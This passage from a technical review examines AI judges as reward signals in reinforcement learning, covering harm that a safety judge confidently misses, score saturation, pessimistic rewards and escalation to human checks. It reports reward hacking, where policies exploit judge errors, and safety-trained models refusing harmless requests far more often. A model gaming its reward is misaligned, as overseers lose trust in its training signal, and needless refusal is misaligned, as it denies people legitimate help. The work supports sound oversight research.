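The second difference was in the harm that JEV did not detect. Lee and colleagues count JEV as confident when its harm probability is below 0.07 or at least 0.93. They call a harmful response with a probability below 0.07 a confident miss. Another model, Qwen3Guard, labelled every response in training, but its labels did not affect the reward. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 on Llama. All figures are percentages of the responses to harmful prompts.

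| Reward and seed | Harmful responses | Harmful responses that JEV confidently passed |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, first seed | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Graded, second seed | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Binary, first seed | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Binary, second seed | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

Lee and colleagues ran the graded JEV reward 11 times, including runs with other training settings, with the Qwen policy and with an added helpfulness reward. The amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven of them. It rose significantly in both runs with the binary reward. Labels from a second model, gpt-oss-120b, also showed a rise in both binary runs and a fall in 10 of the 11 graded runs.

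Even in the graded runs, confident misses usually became a larger share of the remaining harm. For the first seed in the table, the share grew from 14% to 18%. Training reduced the harm that JEV missed, but more slowly than the harm it detected. Someone who tracked only the share would have wrongly concluded that the policy was learning to fool the judge.

The binary reward treats every response to which JEV gives a harm probability below 0.5 as perfect. This is one plausible reason why a cutoff at 0.5 increases harm that JEV scores below 0.07. In a group with seven refusals at 0.01 and one subtly harmful answer at 0.06, all eight get the same binary reward. With the graded reward, GRPO gives the harmful answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as if JEV had given it a probability of 1. The graded reward thus still discourages some responses well below the cutoff.

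Lee and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism. When they split the prompts by topic afterwards, the rise under the binary reward was 5.2 percentage points for medical prompts and 6.7 for mental-health prompts, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points elsewhere. That pattern depended on Qwen3Guard's labels, and results from gpt-oss-120b did not confirm it.

A graded reward doesn't guarantee a good result with every judge. When Lee and colleagues used probabilities from WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward, confidently passed harm rose significantly for one seed, from 0.95% to 2.01%, as judged by gpt-oss-120b. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled few of these responses unsafe, and its labels showed no rise.

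### Safety gains and their cost

The next table gives the results for each seed at the end of training. HarmBench, a standard safety test, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. AlpacaEval measures helpfulness, here as the share of comparisons the trained model won against its starting version.

| Policy and reward | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
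| Llama, before training | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, graded | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, binary | 16.3%, 16.7% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama, graded with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | – |
| Qwen, graded | 5.3%, 4.7% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, graded with helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

On Llama, the graded reward did far better than the binary one with the first seed and barely better with the second. The second graded run was at 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300, so the choice of checkpoint matters about as much as the choice of reward. The binary reward cut successful HarmBench attacks by more than 40%, so it would have looked acceptable on that benchmark alone, which doesn't show the rise in confidently passed harm.

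Training on safety alone made the models much less helpful. This is unsurprising, because on ordinary prompts the reward only discouraged refusals and gave no credit for quality. Llama's answers on AlpacaEval shrank from 444 tokens to 183 for one seed and 283 for the other. Qwen also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of such requests, rose from 18% to 48% for one seed and 77% for the other.

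To restore helpfulness, Lee and colleagues asked JEV to rate responses to the non-harmful prompts from 0 to 4 and added the mean of the resulting score distribution to the reward. Llama then beat its starting version on AlpacaEval while staying safe, and Qwen recovered most of the drop in its score. This shows that a mean score can work as a reward, but they did not compare it with the most probable score.

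### What people made of the confident misses

Before any training, JEV confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) in a set of 1,609 that people had labelled, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Its ECE on the same set was only 0.014. This low error is compatible with the misses because JEV was confident about roughly 1,300 responses, and the misses are a little over 2% of those. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would pass about 20 harmful responses among 1,000 that it gave a 2% chance of being harmful.

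Other classifiers have much the same weakness. Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that JEV missed, compared with about three if their errors had been independent. Raising the confidence required to pass a response to 0.99 reduced JEV's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but 63% of all responses would then have needed a second judge.

To check the labels from training, two people reviewed 200 responses from the end of two graded Llama runs. The sample included 60 responses that JEV had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 13.3% of those were harmful according to the final human label, and Lee and colleagues estimate that the labelling models overstated the level of confident misses seven- to nine-fold. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They did not review any binary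 runs, so the evidence that harmful responses were confidently passed more often in those runs rests on two AI models' labels.

JEV confidently passed ten responses whose final label was harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two much stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught the same one. The judges may all share a blind spot. The ten cases may also be debatable, since the two reviewers never both called the same one harmful. Either way, the developer can't count on a stronger judge to catch the harmful responses that JEV confidently passes.

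Lee and colleagues also tried escalation during training, sending JEV's uncertain verdicts to GPT-4o-mini, so JEV's confident misses never reached the second judge. On Llama, escalation raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 26% and 16% with the graded reward alone to 50% and 39%, without making the policy clearly safer.

### True or false against a rating

Lee and colleagues compared only the two extremes, a cutoff and a nearly continuous probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested an intermediate scale. Their two judges assessed medical and scientific answers on each criterion in a rubric, either as true or false or with a rating from 0 to 10. They used these judgments to train two policies with fewer than two billion parameters each, and had a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, score the results on four test sets.

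Ratings gave the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the two formats were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would still win at least ten about 23% of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence that ratings are better. The result depended on the judge. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings won seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B, they won three of eight.

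Ratings lowered the share of response pairs with equal rewards in all eight training set-ups. In seven of them, ratings also lowered the share of groups in which every response got the same reward. But ratings did not consistently make the judges more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B agreed less often with a panel of three stronger models when it gave ratings, even though it trained better policies that way. This may be because a policy gains more from many slightly unreliable distinctions than from a few reliable ones.

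The gains may be smaller than Lee and colleagues' because the true/false reward was already graded. An answer that meets four of five equally weighted criteria earns 0.8 either way. The ratings were ordinary written scores, so a developer could get these gains without a score distribution.

A second comparison in the same paper suggests caution about small differences. Policies did best in 12 of 16 settings when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it, and in three when it gave the verdict alone. An explanation can't influence a verdict that comes before it, so the difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Some of these differences are as large as the average gain from ratings.

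Rounding scores also loses information. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) gives the example of a proof that deserves 3.8 on a five-point scale, which a judge limited to whole numbers must score as 4. The paper proposes training the judge so that the mean of its token-based distribution recovers the 3.8. Rounding matters most when the score is a training target, because proofs that deserve 3.6 and 4.4 would earn the same reward.

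### When nearly every answer gets the top score

A scale with many levels doesn't help if the judge uses only the highest one. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plans for programming problems. A second, fixed model turned the plans into code. The reward combined whether the code passed its tests with a quality score for the plan, weighted by how much the plan had helped the second model.

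When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied the quality score, it gave the maximum to 573 of 600 logged plans. The trained planner solved 51.5% of test problems, slightly fewer than the 52.3% it solved when the reward depended only on the tests. When Han and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model they had trained to tell good plans from subtly flawed ones, the planner solved 54.9%. Part of that model's score was the mean of its predicted distribution over five quality levels, but its training also differed, so the gain doesn't come from the mean alone.

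Han and colleagues show mathematically why a saturated judge adds so little. If the judge gives every plan in a group the same quality score c, a plan's expected reward is 0.5(1 + c) times its chance of passing the tests, minus an amount that is the same for every plan in the group. GRPO removes both the shift and the scaling, so the judge contributes nothing and the plans are ranked only by test results.

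*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same saturation in machine translation. Judges that scored one translation at a time often gave top marks to translations of very different quality. Showing the judge all the candidates together raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking accuracy from 56% to 70% on average, and from 51% to 89% on a hard set with idioms and slang. The accuracy measure normally counts a tie as a mistake, so some of the gain comes from having fewer ties.

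Taking the mean of a token-based distribution also breaks ties, but it wouldn't help with a plausible mistranslation that the judge detects only when comparing it with a better one. If the judge scored that translation alone, it would put most of the probability on the wrong score.

Sometimes every answer in a group deserves the top score. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested several remedies for this and found that adding wrong answers to the group worked best, while changing the reward statistics was less reliable.

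### Noise within a group

When scores do differ, the differences may come from the judge instead of the answers. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, define a signal-to-noise ratio for this: the variance of true quality within a group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. For an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean, the chance that its advantage has the right sign is

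Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)),

where G is the number of answers in the group and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed. In a group of eight, the chance is 98% at a ratio of 4, 86% at a ratio of 1, and 70% at a ratio of ¼. Averaging four independent runs of the judge quadruples the ratio, which would turn the 70% into 86%.

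Rerunning a judge doesn't reveal all of its errors, though. Zheng and colleagues had three judges score travel plans written for groups of two to eight people. They then rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order. At temperature zero, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same text identical scores every time, but the variance of its scores across the rewrites reached 1.72 for one set of plans (a standard deviation of about 1.3 points). For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, the variance across rewrites averaged 1.10 over the three judges, compared with 0.42 across exact repeats.

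With an error variance of 1.10, the chance of the right sign would be about 85% if the true quality of the plans in a group had a standard deviation of one point, and about 70% if the standard deviation were half a point. A score distribution sampled by judging exactly the same text repeatedly would miss most of this uncertainty, and averaging those scores wouldn't remove it. The judge would have to score several rewordings of each answer, which would take a lot of compute during training.

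More averaging may also help little when another source of noise dominates. Han and colleagues estimated each plan's usefulness by running the second model one, three or five times with the plan and without it. The final planners solved 53.8%, 54.9% and 53.2% of problems, respectively. The upper bound Han and colleagues give for the reward's variance falls from 0.19 with one run to 0.10 with three, but only to 0.09 with five, because the other half of the reward depends on a single test result, which stays just as noisy. They suggest that five runs did worse than three because the extra averaging smoothed away useful contrasts. But averaging doesn't change the expected reward, so chance variation between training runs is at least as likely to explain the drop.

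### Good overall agreement, poor choices

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over a whole dataset. Much of that correlation can be irrelevant to GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's test of 5,000 prompts with four answers each, GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 100. The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

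Some prompts lead to better answers than others, and these differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge that can identify the easy prompts can therefore produce scores that correlate fairly well with the reference scores, even if it cannot pick the best answer to any given prompt.

Landesberg then used the judge for best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers, here four, and keeps the one with the highest score. The judge's choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have achieved. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The judge used only about 20 of the 101 scores on its scale and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

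The judge could often tell which of two answers was better even when it had given them the same score. In a separate test on pairs, Landesberg asked it directly which answer was better. When its separate scores were tied but the reference scores differed, it nearly always chose a winner, and 78.5% of those choices were right. Over all 7,000 pairs, asking directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures.

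Landesberg tested selection and did not train a policy, but GRPO depends on the same comparisons within a prompt. When two answers get the same score, GRPO cannot favor either one over the other. A developer choosing a reward judge should check its correlation within prompts and its tie rate, preferably on several answers from the policy it will train.

### A full distribution against its own mean

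All of these experiments score each answer with a single number and vary how fine-grained or accurate that number is. A brief literature search found no reinforcement learning experiment that compared using a full score distribution as the reward with using its mean.

Wang, He and colleagues use a reward model whose random draws form a distribution of scores that partly tracks human disagreement. The distribution had several separate peaks for 63% of the answers that some raters scored low for helpfulness and others scored high, but for only 38% of the answers on which raters differed by at most one point. An eight-billion-parameter policy trained with this model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two conventional reward models. But they describe the mean of the draws as the reward for this kind of training. The result therefore suggests that modelling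 a distribution can produce a better mean, but doesn't show whether the policy would have gained from using the rest of the distribution.

They did test the spread in best-of-N selection, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's mean as a simple penalty for uncertainty. This improved accuracy in all nine reported settings, by between 0.06 and 0.38 percentage points. Those gains are tiny compared with the nine points that one version of the model gained from averaging 32 draws instead of using one. A penalty could matter more in training, where a policy has far more opportunity to find answers that a reward model overrates than it would with a fixed set of candidates.

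## Lowering the reward where the judge is uncertain

A judge that badly overrates only a few answers can do a lot of damage in training, because the policy learns to write whatever scores highly. It can then raise its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of writing better answers, which is called reward hacking. One defence is to lower the reward wherever the judge is uncertain, on the assumption that uncertain scores are more likely to be badly wrong. This pessimistic reward depends on the spread of the score distribution as well as its mean.

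### How optimisation finds overrated answers

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but has a feature that makes the judge score it above every good answer. A best-of-N system picks such an answer whenever one is among the N candidates. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1.6% for 16 candidates and 40% for 512, compared with 0.1% for an answer picked at random. Adding candidates improves the result at first because they include more good answers, but eventually the system mostly picks overrated ones. Training selects for high scores repeatedly, and each update makes overrated answers more common, so later updates reward them more often.

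*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. In the usual experiment, a large "gold" reward model labels comparisons in place of human raters, and a smaller reward model learns from those labels and supplies the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the original result as a gold score that rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point and then declined.

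A pessimistic reward is meant to penalise only the answers whose scores are uncertain, whereas the KL penalty applies to every departure from the starting policy.

### Deriving the pessimistic reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a reward by imagining an adversary. Let p be the distribution over the rewards an answer might deserve. The adversary can replace p with any other distribution Q to make the expected reward lower, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

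minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p).

To find the minimum, take the distribution

Q*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which shifts probability from high rewards to low ones. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p) = β × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and the term before it is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, which leaves

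pessimistic reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Answer B has half its probability on 1 and half on 5. With β = 4, the two exponentials are 0.779 and 0.287, their average is 0.533, and the reward is −4 × log 0.533 = 2.52. Equivalently, the adversary moves the split from 50/50 to 73/27, which lowers the mean to 2.08, and the penalty for the move adds 0.44, giving the same 2.52. Answer A has all its probability on 3. Moving any of it to another score would carry an infinite penalty, so A's reward stays at 3 for any β.

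| Reward for answer B | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 2.52 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 2.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Optimistic | 3.48 | 4.33 | 4.65 |

When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the pessimistic reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become almost free, and the reward falls to the worst score that has any probability at all. In between, the formula expands into a series:

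mean − variance/(2β) + third central moment/(6β²) − …

For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the mean minus a multiple of the variance is exact. Ratings from 1 to 5 aren't normally distributed, so for them the formula is only an approximation. In the table, the approximation is good at β = 4, but at β = 0.5 it gives B a reward of −1, which is below the lowest possible rating of 1.

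Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles of reward models, because even the variance estimated from five members has a typical error of about 71%, and estimates of the higher terms are less accurate still. A judge that reports a probability for every score doesn't have this problem, so a developer can use the exact formula.

For simplicity, they also set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, while noting that the two have different roles and need not match. This could lower rewards drastically. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. With that β, the reward for an answer with a 99% chance of a 5 and a 1% chance of a 1 would drop from 4.96 to 1.18. (The variance approximation would give 2.98, so it can also produce too small a reduction.) A tiny probability on the lowest score could then decide the reward, and tiny probabilities are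 among the least reliable in a judge's output.

The optimistic counterpart, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], reverses both signs. Hahami and colleagues derive it by shifting rewards so that the highest is zero, then treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer counts as optimal. Averaging that probability over the possible rewards favours uncertain answers, because a possible 5 raises the average more than a possible 1 lowers it. Under that assumption, this would be the right Bayesian treatment if the developer had no concern about robustness, but robustness is a concern if the policy is likely to find and exploit overrated answers. Ordinary policy-gradient training on random ratings produces neither version, because it treats B as a 3.

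GRPO makes β harder to choose. In a group that contains only A and B, dividing by the standard deviation gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1 at every β in the table. When the means are nearly equal, even a mild penalty can determine the whole update.

### Ensembles of trained reward models

The early experiments all used trained reward models, not prompted AI judges. Researchers trained several models with different random seeds and measured uncertainty by the spread of their scores.

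In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five small reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. They measured the results with a gold reward model with seven billion parameters. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

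With noisy labels and best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over single reward models. The gold score eventually declined when selection used the mean, but not when it used either of the cautious rules. In reinforcement learning with PPO, an older alternative to GRPO, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, and adding a small KL coefficient of 0.01 stopped it. Stopping it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

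Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when λ was 0.1. Training on the mean therefore moved the policy towards answers on which the reward models disagreed, which the penalty should prevent. But the formula sets λ to 1/(2β), so a KL coefficient β of 0.01 would require a λ of 50, which is 500 times as large as 0.1. These results support a variance penalty, but not tying its strength to the KL coefficient.

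In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found less support for pessimism. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. At the largest model size, best-of-N summaries chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, and averaged 85.3% for single reward models. Using the ensemble's mean score usually worked about as well as using the mean minus the standard deviation, while using the lowest score worked worse overall. Most of the benefit came from averaging diverse models, and penalising their disagreement added little.

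The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference in score between two answers to a prompt, so each member of an ensemble can add its own constant to all its scores. The lowest score would then often come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss to remove these constants. AI judges that score from 1 to 5 nominally share a scale, but a developer would still have to correct for harsh and lenient judges before treating differences between their scores as uncertainty.

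Ensembles take extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for less demanding measures of uncertainty. No method has clearly proved best, and *RewardUQ* found that the best choice depended on the case. It tested the methods' accuracy and uncertainty estimates but did not use them in reinforcement learning.

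### Reward models that predict a spread

A single reward model can also learn to predict a distribution. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) attributes the distribution's spread to hidden context, meaning differences between raters or their instructions that the data don't record. Its combined training set included judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. A response that complies with a harmful request can score well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so it should get a wide distribution.

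The experiment measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeeded against the reward model. For a version that predicts a probability for each reward level, switching from the mean to a risk-averse score cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. For a version that predicts only a mean and a variance, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.4%. A standard reward model trained on the same data had a jailbreak rate of 25.1%.

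In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained policies with a quantile reward model. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, the model predicts 19 quantiles, which are the values below which 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the ratings should fall. It combines the attributes' quantiles using weights that depend on the prompt. Dorka trained the risk-averse policy to maximise the expected value of −exp(−λr). This ranks answers exactly as the pessimistic reward does when β is 1/λ, although the gaps between their scores differ.

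The risk-averse policy ended with higher values for the lowest quantiles (5% to 25%) than a policy trained on the mean, and about the same mean. However, the same reward model provided both the rewards and these measurements, so the result can't show whether the policy wrote fewer bad answers or learned to exploit the reward model's predictions.

Dorka's way of combining attributes also hides some conflicts between them. It averages the quantiles, so with equal weights, an answer that is certain to get a 1 for helpfulness and a 0 for harmlessness receives a combined score of 0.5 with no uncertainty. The penalty therefore applies to disagreement about each attribute, but not to an answer that everyone agrees is both helpful and harmful.

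### Penalised best-of-N selection

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also uses a trained reward model, but penalises unfamiliar answers instead of disagreement. A second, smaller network learns to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers from the policy. If its prediction for a new answer has a large error, that answer is probably unlike the ones it was trained on. The selection score is the reward minus a multiple of this error. The method doesn't need labels of which answers are correct.

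A Llama model with three billion parameters wrote up to 512 candidate answers to each question. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the number of candidates that worked best and then at 512.

| Test | Reward only | Reward with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
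| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the only test whose questions Yu and colleagues had used to train the second network. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model completely and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of their examples, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the requested format, and the penalty moved that answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000.

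One larger design for the second network roughly halved the prediction error, but accuracy with the largest number of candidates fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that such a network also predicts the reward model's state well on unusual answers, so its errors no longer show which answers are unusual.

### What is known about AI judges

Prompted judges also overrate wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the judge's scores for 300 answers to competition maths problems exceeded the true rate of correct answers by 0.143 under strict instructions and by 0.290 under lenient ones. When the judge picked the best of 16 programs, its scores were too high or too low depending on the wording of the instructions.

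But selection by an AI judge doesn't always go wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues used judges to choose among a policy's answers without a penalty. The average gain over a single answer, as scored by a separate, stronger judge, grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. Choosing among 40 candidates applies much less optimization pressure than choosing among 512 or training for a long time.

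*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average log probability of "Yes" from four small models, including the policy itself, as the reward. This average is mildly pessimistic when judges disagree. If two judges give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, averaging the logs is equivalent to a probability of 0.3, whereas the plain mean is 0.5. This did not prevent reward hacking. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

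*Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer to an explicit penalty. It trains a four-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on rubric scores from several AI judges, and uses a confidence term of 1/(1 + variance). The term would be 1 for A and 0.2 for B. A multiplier like this lowers an uncertain positive score but raises an uncertain negative one, so its effect depends on where zero falls on the scale.

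A calibrated judge may not need a penalty for uncertainty, at least in a short training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps. The reward was a decision model's calibrated probability that the final answer was correct. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% from training with the answer key, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. In a separate run on problems the policy usually failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct.

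A pessimistic version of their reward would have ranked the answers in the same order. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the judge gives a probability q of being correct, the formula becomes −β log(1 − q + q × exp(−1/β)), which increases with q. With a yes/no judge, pessimism can therefore change the gaps between rewards but not the ranking. It can change the ranking only if the judge uses at least three scores or the developer has separate information about how reliable q is.

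### Errors that leave no spread

A penalty on disagreement can't detect a mistake that every judge makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. About 8% of the responses in their helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the members of each ensemble rewarded the same habits, so disagreement between their scores didn't reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy into regions far from the reward models' data, where the models all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

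*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges on the one the true reward would produce, provided the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, the policy converges on the one that is best under the biased reward. Lowering the reward for uncertainty doesn't solve this problem, because a confident but wrong judgment has a narrow distribution and gets almost no deduction.

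Measures of unfamiliarity, such as Yu and colleagues' method, might catch some of these cases. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that hacked responses appear as outliers in the internal representation of their trained reward model. They penalise a response's distance from the starting policy's typical responses and prove that this amounts to a pessimistic objective in that representation. The drawback is that penalising unfamiliarity can also lower the reward for responses that are unusual because they are very good.

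### The blandness objection

The main objection to penalising a judge's spread is that the spread may reflect real disagreement among raters. Suppose 80% of raters would give a direct answer to a contested political question a 5, and 20% would give it a 1. The answer's mean score is 4.2, but with β at 1 its pessimistic reward is 2.54, lower than that of an evasive answer that everyone gives a 3. With β at 4, which penalises spread less, the direct answer gets 3.82 and the evasive one still gets 3. A strong penalty can thus teach the policy to avoid saying anything that a minority would dislike, even when most people would much prefer a direct answer.

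None of the experiments above measured blandness on contested questions, so nobody knows how large this effect is. In related work, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when AI judges share a doubt, the policy trained on their reward learns to refuse, and that using a jury of judges doesn't remove the problem.

Some researchers penalise disagreement on purpose. Dorka argues that even occasional bad answers can put users off, so a chatbot should avoid responses that some people find excellent and others poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards both for disagreement in preferences and for the model's lack of knowledge. The jailbreak results show that penalising disagreement can be useful, since a response that one group of raters considers dangerous may deserve a low reward even if another group likes it. But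 this means deciding whose objections should count, and a developer can do that more openly by assigning a value to each score, as described earlier.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the reward unchanged and restricts the policy only where the reward looks suspicious. It is designed for image generators with trained and rule-based rewards. It compares how highly the main reward ranks an image within its batch with the average ranking from two other reward models, then applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the main reward overrates most by this measure. An image that the main reward ranks lower than the others do isn't treated as suspicious, whereas a variance penalty would count disagreement in either direction. Applied to text, this method would keep the policy near its usual answers on questions where the reward is in doubt, which guards against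 blandness only if those answers aren't already bland.

### The spread the formula needs

The strongest reply is that the objection applies to the wrong distribution. In Hahami and colleagues' formula, p describes uncertainty about the reward an answer deserves, and they say that the variance is useful only if it tracks ignorance uncertainty. If the developer's goal is the average rating, and the judge is certain that raters split evenly between 1 and 5 on answer B, then all of p is at the average, 3. The pessimistic reward is therefore also 3, the same as for A. The deductions in the earlier table are right only if the judge is uncertain whether everyone will give B a 1 or everyone will give it a 5.

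Most cases will be in between. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that 30% or 70% of raters will give B a 5, with the rest giving it a 1. The average rating is then either 2.2 or 3.8. With β at 1, the pessimistic reward is 2.71, compared with 1.67 if the developer puts the individual ratings into the formula. The remaining deduction would shrink as the judge learned more about the raters.

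A judge's token probabilities don't provide this distribution directly, and neither does a model trained to predict individual ratings. Disagreement within an ensemble is closer to the uncertainty used in the formula, but it can also stay low on unfamiliar inputs. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* tested reward models on unfamiliar kinds of input and found that two of the comparison methods gave nearly the same uncertainty in every domain.

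The distribution also has to be calibrated. If a judge overstates the standard deviation of an answer's reward by a factor of two, the variance penalty is four times too large. Hahami and colleagues suggest training the judge with a strictly proper scoring rule and using AI feedback that includes a stated confidence. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether the distribution from such a judge would give a policy better rewards than the mean alone.

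## Using the spread to decide what humans should check

When a judge is uncertain about an answer, a developer can have a person check the verdict instead of lowering the reward. People can't check every verdict, so the developer has to use the judge's uncertainty to help choose which ones to check. But checking can't resolve every kind of uncertainty, and the judge may be confident when it is wrong.

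### Setting a threshold

Systems usually decide whether to escalate an item using a single measure of the judge's confidence, such as the probability of its most likely verdict. The system accepts the verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the item to a stronger judge or a person. Raising the threshold reduces errors among accepted verdicts but also reduces coverage, the share of items the judge settles by itself.

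Accepting every verdict that has at least 90% confidence keeps errors to 10% or less only if the judge is calibrated. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this rule with Llama-3.1-70B on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, and 18.4% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

Setting the threshold on labelled items is safer. The developer runs the judge on a few hundred of them, sorts the verdicts by confidence and sees how low the threshold can go before the error rate exceeds the target. But the observed error rate can be lower than the true rate by chance. With 5 errors among 100 accepted verdicts, the observed rate is 5%, but a true rate of 9.1% would still produce 5 or fewer errors one time in ten. With 25 errors among 500, the observed rate is also 5%, but the true rate that would produce 25 or fewer errors one time in ten is 6.5%. Trying many thresholds makes the problem worse, because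 the developer is more likely to pick one that did well on the labelled items by chance.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how often such a threshold fails. They used 500 labelled pairs of summaries to find the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 seemed to agree with the human majority 90% of the time. On new pairs, GPT-4 reached 90% agreement in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

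### Guarantees for accepted verdicts

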